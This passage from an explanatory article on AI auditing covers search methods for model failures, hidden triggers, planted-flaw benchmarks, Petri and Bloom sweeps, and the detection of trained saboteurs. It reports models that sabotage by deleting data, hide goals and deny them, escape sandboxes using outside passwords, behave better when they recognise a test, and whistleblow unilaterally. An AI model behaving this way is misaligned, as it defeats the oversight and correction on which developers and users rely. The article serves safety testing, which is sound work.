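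Keeping only the worst prompt in each cell can make failures look more continuous on a map than they are. The program ran 15,000 queries per model, or about 38 for each of Llama's filled cells. If Llama failed on a random 7% of prompts, a cell with 38 prompts would have a 94% chance of containing a failure. For GPT-OSS-20B, with about 66 queries per filled cell, random failures on 1.5% of prompts would make about 63% of the cells fail, and the failing cells would be mixed with safe ones. These percentages are only illustrative, because the real queries were not spread evenly over the cells. But they closely match the published totals, so the totals are only weak evidence that the failures are continuous.

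The same problem affects the jumps. Fewer prompts in a cell mean fewer chances to find a bad response there. If the model that places prompts on the grid rarely gives certain authority scores, the cells at those scores will look safer than their neighbours.

The maps depend on the search method and the failure cut-off as well as the target model. On GPT-OSS-20B, PAIR filled 395 cells on the same grid with the same budget, and only 73 failed. A method that appends optimised strings to prompts filled 217 cells and found no failures. GPT-5-Mini's worst grade was 0.50 and its filled cells averaged 0.47, so at least two-thirds of them would have failed at a cut-off of 0.4.

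A better map would show the share of prompts that fail in each cell. The program could save every result without running extra queries, but those prompts descend from ones it had already chosen for their bad responses. A fairer check would be to write 20 new prompts for each filled cell without looking at earlier grades. For Llama, this would take 7,880 queries, about half the original budget, and would easily distinguish a cell where 80% of prompts fail from one where 5% do.

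### Adding attributes to a failure

Local smoothness can also run in one direction, from simple inputs to more detailed ones. *Failure Atlas* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested text-to-image models and assumed that adding details to a description makes it harder to draw, so if a model can't draw a dog, the search skips the jumping dog. The search starts with 758 things to draw and adds one attribute to each, then a second. It generates 25 images per description and counts the description as failing if fewer than 80% of a judge model's answers about the images match the description.

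For Stable Diffusion 1.5, skipping left only 4.2% of the descriptions with two attributes to test. The assumption has exceptions. "A red strawberry" can be easier to draw than "a strawberry" because the extra word makes the request clearer. Chen and colleagues call such cases rare, but the search never tests the descriptions it skips, so its results can't show how rare they are. Testing 300 randomly chosen skipped descriptions would take 7,500 images, less than 0.1% of the 11 million they generated for that model. If all 300 failed, the 3/*n* rule would put the share of exceptions below about 1%.

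The assumption works in only one direction, because a description can fail even when its simpler versions pass. The search skipped every description with a simpler version that failed, yet 44% of the 303,893 two-attribute descriptions it tested on Stable Diffusion 1.5 still failed. Some of these failures may be judging errors, since the judge agreed with people on only about 85% of attributes, close to the 80% cut-off.

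Related descriptions tended to fail together. A predictor trained on earlier results found failures about twice as fast, and finding the first 10,000 failures with two attributes took only 12,500 descriptions. But close neighbours could still differ sharply. One newer program often drew a red tomato when asked for a pink one, yet could draw a purple one. Another often failed to make a camera grey but succeeded with other colours.

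### Failures that need several attributes at once

Language models also have failures that depend on a combination of features. Rahn and colleagues found that a query about the future of technology is far more likely to produce a response about AI ruling humanity if the query is in Chinese and asks for a sequential list. They suspect that training on separate datasets teaches a model accidental links between features such as language, format and topic.

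Suppose a failure needs three independent attributes, each present in 1 query in 50. All three occur together in 1 query in 125,000, so a random tester needs about 375,000 queries for a 95% chance of seeing the failure. If a near-miss score rose reliably with each attribute, the tester could find them one at a time, in about 150 queries on average. If queries with one or two of the attributes score the same as those with none, the score can't guide the search until a query has all three.

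Suppose a model fails only when a query has three particular attributes. Close neighbours that reword a failing query but keep all three attributes also fail, while more distant ones that are missing even one attribute pass. A tester who varies only the attributes could wrongly conclude that the failure is isolated.

One remedy is to make suspected attributes more common in the broad stage. If there are 15 attributes and each is included in a fifth of the queries, the average query has three of them, and any particular three occur together in 1 query in 125. About 375 queries then give a 95% chance of seeing the combination. However, some queries will read unnaturally, and the method works only if the list contains the right attributes. With 50 attributes, the average query would have ten, which is more than most queries could hold.

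After finding a failing query, the tester can learn which attributes are necessary by removing one at a time and running 20 queries without it. This takes 200 queries if the failing query has ten attributes. Rahn and colleagues' search similarly tests subsets of the attributes in its current description. To learn how much the failure matters, the tester must also count how often the combination of attributes occurs in real traffic, since it is more common in the boosted queries.

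### Hidden triggers

A hidden trigger is a phrase, code or condition that causes bad behaviour in a model that otherwise acts normally. It may be trained in deliberately or arise by accident from the training data. If the trigger is a six-digit number, each random guess has a one in a million chance of being right, and a guess with five correct digits may get the same harmless response as one with none. No order of guessing beats a random one until the first failure is found. Local smoothness around that failure is almost perfect, because adding the number to nearly any query also produces a failure.

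More queries help little here. A developer can search the training data for rare strings that appear alongside bad behaviour, which takes computing time but no queries to the target model. But outside testers rarely have that data, and harmful training examples don't always look harmful. Testers with access to the model's activations can look for inputs that change them in unusual ways, although a trigger may have no visible effect on the activations until all of it is present.

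Testers can also check whether their search would find a trigger. A colleague trains a copy of the model to misbehave on a trigger that the testers don't know, and the testers run their usual search on the copy. This requires one extra training run and a second search. Success shows only that the search can find triggers like the planted one. A trigger that many ordinary queries share, such as any mention of a certain company, is far easier to find than a secret number.

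### Judges that hide near-misses

With a pass/fail judge, most of the input space is flat for a search program. Researchers in automatic software testing call these flat areas plateaus. *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation* (2025) describes how a program can change an input on a plateau without changing the score.

Replacing the single verdict with several checks doesn't always help. *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate computers, grades each task with a list of checks. Across 15 models, fewer tasks had one to three failed checks than would be expected if checks failed independently. The agents tended to pass every check or fail at least four. *CLASHarness* attributes this to agents misunderstanding a whole task rather than slipping on single steps. A count of failed checks would therefore give a tester few near-misses to follow.

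Measuring how often a query fails over repeated samples gives a finer grade, but it takes many samples. In 300 samples, a query that fails 1% of the time has a 95% chance of failing at least once, while one that fails 0.1% of the time has a 26% chance. Telling the two apart reliably takes more than 300 responses per query. A grading model needs only one response, but the tester has to check that its grades are informative among responses that pass.

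To test whether a score helps find failures, the tester could take the 100 passing queries with the worst scores and 100 passing queries at random, then sample each 50 more times. This takes 10,000 responses and as many judgements. If the random queries fail once per 1,000 samples, they should produce about 5 failures, and the worst-scoring queries should produce about 15 if the score has a lift of 3. Equal counts would suggest the tester is better off without the score.

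### Distances that miss the cause

A measure of distance between prompts can miss a feature that affects whether the model fails. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, two versions of a question with the same answer options in a different order mean practically the same thing, yet usually only one of them fails. Munshi and colleagues' grid has a related weakness. It records how a prompt makes its request but not what it requests, so adjacent cells can fail on unrelated subjects.

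Testers can compare many distances on results they already have, which requires computing some embeddings but no new queries to the target model. However, the best of many distances may look good partly by luck. Broadwater and Broadwater compared 17 ways of ranking prompts and treat the differences between feature sets as exploratory, because their records don't establish that they chose the main version before seeing the 150-response results. A tester can choose the distance on half of the failures and measure its lift on the other half. When failures are rare, this leaves few for each step. Halving Gemma's 214 hidden failures, for example, would leave only 107.

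Failures can also be compared by model behaviour instead of by text. *FailureScope* (2026) groups 1,253 difficult tasks mainly by which of 18 models fail on them, and reports that this is more informative for sorting failures than the content of the tasks. The method can connect failures that look unrelated, since 87% of the groups contain tasks from more than one benchmark. The groups overlap considerably, with a separation score of 0.119 on a scale from −1 to 1. This score measures how cleanly the tasks divide into groups, not how often the neighbours of a failure also fail.

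The tester has to run a new query on the other models too in order to place it by this distance. With 18 other models, each query needs 18 extra responses, though some can come from cheap older models. Like ProEval's predictor, this distance is least useful for a failure that only the target model has.

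## Audits run by AI laboratories and AI agents

An *alignment audit* is a search for behaviour that a model's developers didn't intend, such as flattering users or sabotaging their work. Auditors often don't know what the problem is, so they test widely and then follow up on whatever looks suspicious. People can't hold and read thousands of conversations for every new model, so AI companies leave much of the work to *auditing agents*, language models that plan tests, talk to the target model and report what they find.

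Researchers don't know how many problems an ordinary model has, so they can't tell what share of them an audit found. Instead, they plant flaws in a test model and check whether auditors can find them.

### Planted flaws

Anthropic audits its Claude models before release. Its paper *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three agents that the company built for this work in 2025.

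The breadth-first agent holds hundreds of conversations with the target model in parallel and looks for anything worrying. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced. With only ten behaviours tested, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

The investigator examines a model in depth. It can chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which analyze the model's internal numbers. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes a model trained to pursue a goal and keep it secret. Anthropic tested whether the investigator could find that goal. In one run, the interpretability tools led the investigator to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and further questions confirmed it. The investigator found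 the hidden goal in 13% of runs and tended to fixate on its early guesses.

When Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose from 13% to 42%. Just four independent runs, each with a 13% chance of success, would include at least one success 43% of the time, so combining many runs helped less than it could have. Either the runs tended to make the same mistakes, or the step that combined them often missed the right answer. Anthropic had also used this puzzle while developing the investigator, which may have inflated both figures.

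The third agent writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher has already named. Its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. Most of the unsuccessful runs involved a few subtle or rare behaviours.

A larger set of planted flaws gives a better idea of what agents miss. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to deny it when asked. Their agent could submit up to ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any of them was right. It succeeded about 37% of the time with ordinary chat alone and more than 50% of the time with the best tools. In these tools, a second model writes varied prompts, and a program runs them all and returns the answers.

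The agents rarely tested that widely on their own. Even when a tool worked well, they often used it only five to ten times before going back to ordinary conversation. Sheshadri and colleagues think this partly explains why the automatic version did better.

One of their models has a kind of hidden trigger, giving glowing feedback to Anthropic researchers and treating everyone else normally. Following up on its answers to other users, however extensively, would not reveal the difference. The successful tool had the target model write messages as if it were the user, and some of them began by mentioning a job at Anthropic. When the tool sent these messages back to the model, the model responded with flattery.

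### Petri's wide sweeps

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced a public tool for broad audits. A person writes *seed instructions*, each describing a scenario and what to try in it. An auditing agent then plays the user, invents the results of any tools the target model calls, and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. A judge model grades each transcript on 36 scales, and researchers read the transcripts with the most worrying grades.

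Anthropic first ran Petri on 14 models with 111 seeds. Five auditing models each used every seed on every target model, so each target took part in 555 conversations. Some targets deceived users, undermined human oversight or helped with harmful requests. Some also tried to report a fictional employer's wrongdoing to outsiders.

Researchers then studied the whistleblowing in focused, controlled tests. After reading transcripts from Claude Sonnet 3.7, they picked out four features of the scenarios that might affect whether a model reported wrongdoing, and varied each one across several models. Models reported wrongdoing more often when they were working on their own than when a user was waiting for their answer, and more often when the company's leaders were involved. Some even tried to report a company for dumping clean water into the ocean, which suggests that they were partly reacting to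 how the story was told.

The breadth of such a sweep still depends on people. Anthropic found that models were good at writing variants of a scenario but poor at inventing realistic ones from scratch. Running every seed ten times wouldn't reveal a problem that appears only in a scenario nobody thought of. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds covering situations such as several AI systems colluding, which brought the total to 181.

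It also tried to make the scenarios more realistic, because many models now recognise tests and may behave better in them. More realistic seeds and a filter for implausible messages reduced signs of this *evaluation awareness* in Claude models by a median of 47%. However, the changes often placed the opportunity to misbehave later in the conversation and surrounded it with routine material. Some models never noticed the opportunity, which can raise their scores on the more realistic tests.

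### A blind test of the whole process

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether Anthropic's own audit would catch a model working against the company. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two harmless versions for comparison. Petri then produced about 2,100 transcripts per model from about 700 seeds, and one researcher had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

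The researcher identified all five models correctly. Petri's summary and average grades revealed only one of the three saboteurs, although its grades for individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage by the other two. That sabotage did not stand out in the averages because all five models, including the harmless ones, also misbehaved in other ways.

A low average grade can hide a few bad transcripts. If 1% of 2,100 transcripts are graded 9 out of 10 for sabotage and the rest average 2, the overall average is only 2.07, but sorting them from highest to lowest grade puts the 21 bad ones first. Sorting also made the task feasible, since reading all 2,100 transcripts in two hours would have left less than four seconds for each.

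Reading the highest-graded transcripts is a focused stage that needs no further queries to the target model. It worked here partly because the saboteurs did not try to hide their actions. Treutlein and colleagues note that subtler sabotage, or a model that recognised the audit, would be harder to catch. But their harmless models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, which made the saboteurs harder to identify. Average grades alone would have distinguished all three saboteurs from the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

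### Measuring one behaviour with Bloom

Once a sweep has found a behaviour, a developer usually wants to know how often it happens. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) provides a tool for this. The user describes one behaviour, and a language model writes scenarios that might bring it out, acts them out with the target model and passes the transcripts to a judge. The main result is the share of conversations that the judge grades 7 or more out of 10. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues suggest using Petri to find behaviours and Bloom to measure them.

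Bloom distinguished models with a planted quirk from ordinary models for nine of ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model did just as often.

Bloom's diversity setting controls the balance between breadth and depth. At 0.2, a set of 50 tests consists of ten scenarios with five versions of each, while at 1 all 50 scenarios are different. Gupta and colleagues used the setting to study how consistent the grades are, but didn't report which value finds the most failures for a given budget.

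They also repeated each of 50 scenarios five times. Some scenarios brought out the behaviour nearly every time and others hardly ever, but those with middling average grades varied a lot between repeats. A tester with spare queries could therefore learn most by repeating those scenarios, because a single conversation is a poor guide to their average grade.

Bloom's percentages apply only to the scenarios it wrote. A model that flatters users in 30% of scenarios designed to invite flattery could flatter ordinary users far less often.

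### BLOOM-WILT

Plain Bloom writes its scenarios in advance and doesn't use the results of one conversation to plan another. BLOOM-WILT (2026) adds feedback in two places.

In one addition, the auditor tries each scenario several times. Before writing its next opening message, it looks at how the judge graded some of the earlier attempts and chooses a new strategy.

The other addition changes how the target model generates text. At each step, the program calculates the probabilities for the next token twice, once with the model running normally and once after giving it an instruction to show the behaviour and a few opening words that make a refusal less likely. The program favours tokens that are likely in both cases and excludes any whose normal probability is below a fixed minimum. This is meant to find bad replies that the unaltered model could plausibly have written.

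The main comparison used 100 three-turn scenarios designed to get Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, to encourage self-harm. The score is the judge's average grade as a percentage, so it isn't a failure rate.

| Method | Average grade |
|---|---|
| Bloom, one attempt per scenario | 23.5% |
| Bloom, best of several attempts | 51.0% |
| Revised strategies only | 66.2% |
| Reweighted replies only | 99.5% |
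| Both (BLOOM-WILT) | 100% |

Every method except the single attempt was allowed the same amount of computing. Plain Bloom takes about 50 minutes on two graphics cards to make eight attempts at each of 100 scenarios, a total of 2,400 replies from the target model. BLOOM-WILT did better than plain Bloom in 30 of the 32 combinations of four small models and eight behaviours.

Most of the gain in the table comes from the reweighted replies, so the table is only modest evidence that learning where to probe next helps. Revising strategies still raised the grade from 51.0% to 66.2% without any change to how the target model chose its words.

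Average token probability may also make the replies look more natural than they are. The unaltered model gave the tokens in BLOOM-WILT's replies an average probability of 56%, compared with 51% for plain Bloom's. But a reply can have a high average and still be very unlikely. Suppose a 100-token reply contains five tokens with a 2% probability and 95 with a 60% probability. The average is 57%, yet the model would make those five unlikely choices together only about 3 times in a billion. BLOOM-WILT is useful for collecting examples to study or train against, but estimating how often the unaltered model would produce them would require correcting for the reweighting, as importance sampling does.

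### The system cards of 2026

AI companies publish their audit results in *system cards*, which are reports on how they tested a new model. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, Anthropic's main audit runs 2,300 sessions per model from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. Treutlein and colleagues ran about three conversations on each of 700 scenarios, so Anthropic's audit covers many more scenarios with almost the same number of conversations.

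The cards mostly report how a model compares with earlier ones. Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model so far on this audit, and reported a slight regression in overall misaligned behaviour for Claude Mythos 5.1. Such comparisons are informative if the scenarios stay the same, but the absolute grades mean little because they depend on how many scenarios give the model a chance to misbehave.

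Anthropic also runs focused tests on behaviour it already considers dangerous. One uses a *sandbox*, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. A model could solve most of them only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

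The fall is large, but part of it could come from models recognising the test. The latest models voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model. In the separate behavioural audit, investigators used interpretability tools to look for cases where awareness of being tested influenced the model's behaviour. They found this influence in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). Cheema points out that the system card gives little information about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Running more scenarios of the same kind wouldn't answer those questions.

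Anthropic supplements simulated conversations with other ways of finding problems. A system card it published in June 2026 lists an automated audit, reports from pilot users, monitoring of the model's use inside the company and a review of the model's training data. The last three can reveal problems that nobody wrote a scenario for.

### Searchers that settle too early

Agents decide when to stop searching broadly, and there is good evidence that they often stop too soon. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured this on puzzles with known answers. In one puzzle, a model searches for the highest point of a hidden curve by choosing numbers between 0 and 10 and learning the curve's height at each. The curve has seven low hills, none higher than 5, and one narrow peak 20 high. The score is the greatest height found divided by the greatest possible, so a model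 that settles on a low hill scores at most about 0.25.

JafariRaviz and colleagues compared ten model set-ups with a simple program that spends 80% of its queries (about 38 of 48) on points spread across the whole range and the rest close to the best point found so far. In a failed run that they illustrate, the small model Qwen2.5-7B searched broadly for six queries and spent the other 42 near low peaks.

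They also divided the 48 queries among separate runs that couldn't see each other's results, and kept the best answer. These are the average scores for some of the models:

| Searcher | One run of 36 | One run of 48 | Two runs of 24 | Four runs of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple program | 0.94 | 0.97 | | |
| GPT-5 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5-nano, medium reasoning | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
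| Qwen3-8B | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.66 |

A bigger query budget hardly helped, and six of the ten set-ups scored lower with 48 queries than with 36. Splitting the budget between several runs usually raised the score. JafariRaviz and colleagues compared a single run with two, three and four runs for every set-up, on this puzzle and two others. Splitting the budget gave a higher score in 81 of the 90 comparisons, a lower score in eight and the same score in one.

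Splitting a long run into shorter ones helps when a searcher wastes the later part of the long run. If one run of 48 queries has a 20% chance of success, two runs of 24 do better when each has more than a 10.6% chance, which is slightly over half the longer run's chance. In principle, splitting can't beat the best possible single run, because one searcher could ask all the same questions and would also know the earlier answers.

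JafariRaviz and colleagues also raised Qwen2.5-7B's score with 48 queries from 0.33 to as much as 0.62 by replacing its record of the search with regular summaries that showed where it hadn't looked.

The puzzle is designed so that early commitment works badly, though it would work well on a curve with one wide hill. GPT-5, the most capable model tested, also ran with minimal reasoning, so newer models may search better. Still, Anthropic's investigator had the same weakness on a real auditing task, and it also did better when Anthropic pooled separate runs.

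### CART

In *CART*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) use a formula to choose where to test. Their program first tests each of 12 risk categories once. Before each later test, it draws a random failure rate for every category from a Beta(*f* + 1, *n* − *f* + 1) distribution, where *n* is the number of tests in the category and *f* the number of failures. It then tests the category with the highest draw. This method, called *Thompson sampling*, favours categories that have produced failures but sometimes returns to the others. A category's average draw is 1/3 after one test with no failure, and rises to 1/2 if the next test in that category finds one.

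In one run of 99 tests, the first 12 found nothing and the 13th found a problem. Of the 87 tests after the first 12, 58 went to two categories, which would have received about 15 if the tests had been divided evenly. Zhang and colleagues note that an early success can also draw the search towards similar strategies. To limit repetition, they require each new test to differ from recent ones in features such as language, format or the user's role.

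The static control for CART sent the original prompts to the target model unchanged. The target was Kimi K2.6, and seven models took turns as question writer and judge. The target's failure rate ranged from 8% to 77% across CART's 49 runs. In the control, it ranged from 0% to 5.5%, depending on the judge.

Most of that gap could come from better questions rather than better choices about where to test. The control had no question writer, and the choice of writer accounted for 74% of the variation between CART's runs. GPT-5.5 averaged a 58% failure rate as the writer and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 13%, with the same seven judges. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't isolate the effect of each part. A control in which the same writer produced new questions without seeing any results would do so.

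Early narrowing is also less likely when failures are rare. If every category failed once in 10,000 tests, a run of 1,000 tests would have a 90% chance of finding no failures, and Thompson sampling would spread the tests almost evenly.

### Failures that reached users

Public use tests models much more broadly than any audit. When Anthropic audited its own and OpenAI's models in 2025, it was somewhat reassured that people had already been using them for some time. Failures found only through use can show what kind of testing was missing.

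Google's AI Overviews recommended eating rocks in response to a question that almost nobody had asked before. Repeating typical queries would not have exposed this failure, but a few strange questions with no serious answers online might have. The problem was the breadth of testing, in particular which kinds of question the testers included.

Broad testing, this time across settings, would also have helped reveal the goblin mentions in ChatGPT. Most of them came from the little-used Nerdy personality, so testing each personality equally would have made the pattern much easier to see. A judge model that grades responses for harm would be unlikely to flag the mentions, but a simple comparison of word counts would have worked.

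Finding "calculator hacking", the misuse of the web browser for arithmetic, took many ordinary conversations in a realistic set-up. At GPT-5.4's actual rate, about 8,500 random tests would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. The rate in OpenAI's simulation was about a twentieth of that, so the same chance would take about 176,000 tests. Making the test environment more like the product would have reduced the number of tests needed by more than any choice between breadth and depth.

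The right kind of test for catching the Gemini message that told a student to die depends on how often that conversation leads to such a reply, which nobody has published. If it often does, a broader set of long homework conversations might have found the failure, but neither broad nor focused testing would have had much chance of finding a one-in-a-billion accident.

### Failures that nobody found

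An audit that finds 20 failure modes gives no direct information about how many remain. Comparing two audits can give a rough estimate. If each finds 20 failure modes and 10 are the same, each seems to have found about half, which suggests a total of about 40. But this assumes that the audits are independent. Two agents based on similar models and working from similar scenarios will tend to miss the same failure modes, and the estimate will then be too low.

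Planting flaws in a model lets developers measure how often an audit finds them, but the result applies only to similar flaws. In AuditBench, the agent found flaws that Sheshadri and colleagues had planted with invented documents much more often than the same flaws planted with example conversations. A flaw that arose by accident during ordinary training could be easier or harder to find than either. Developers who plant only obvious flaws will overestimate how much their audits catch. They can make these tests more informative by planting flaws in several ways and including some that are rare or appear only in unusual situations.
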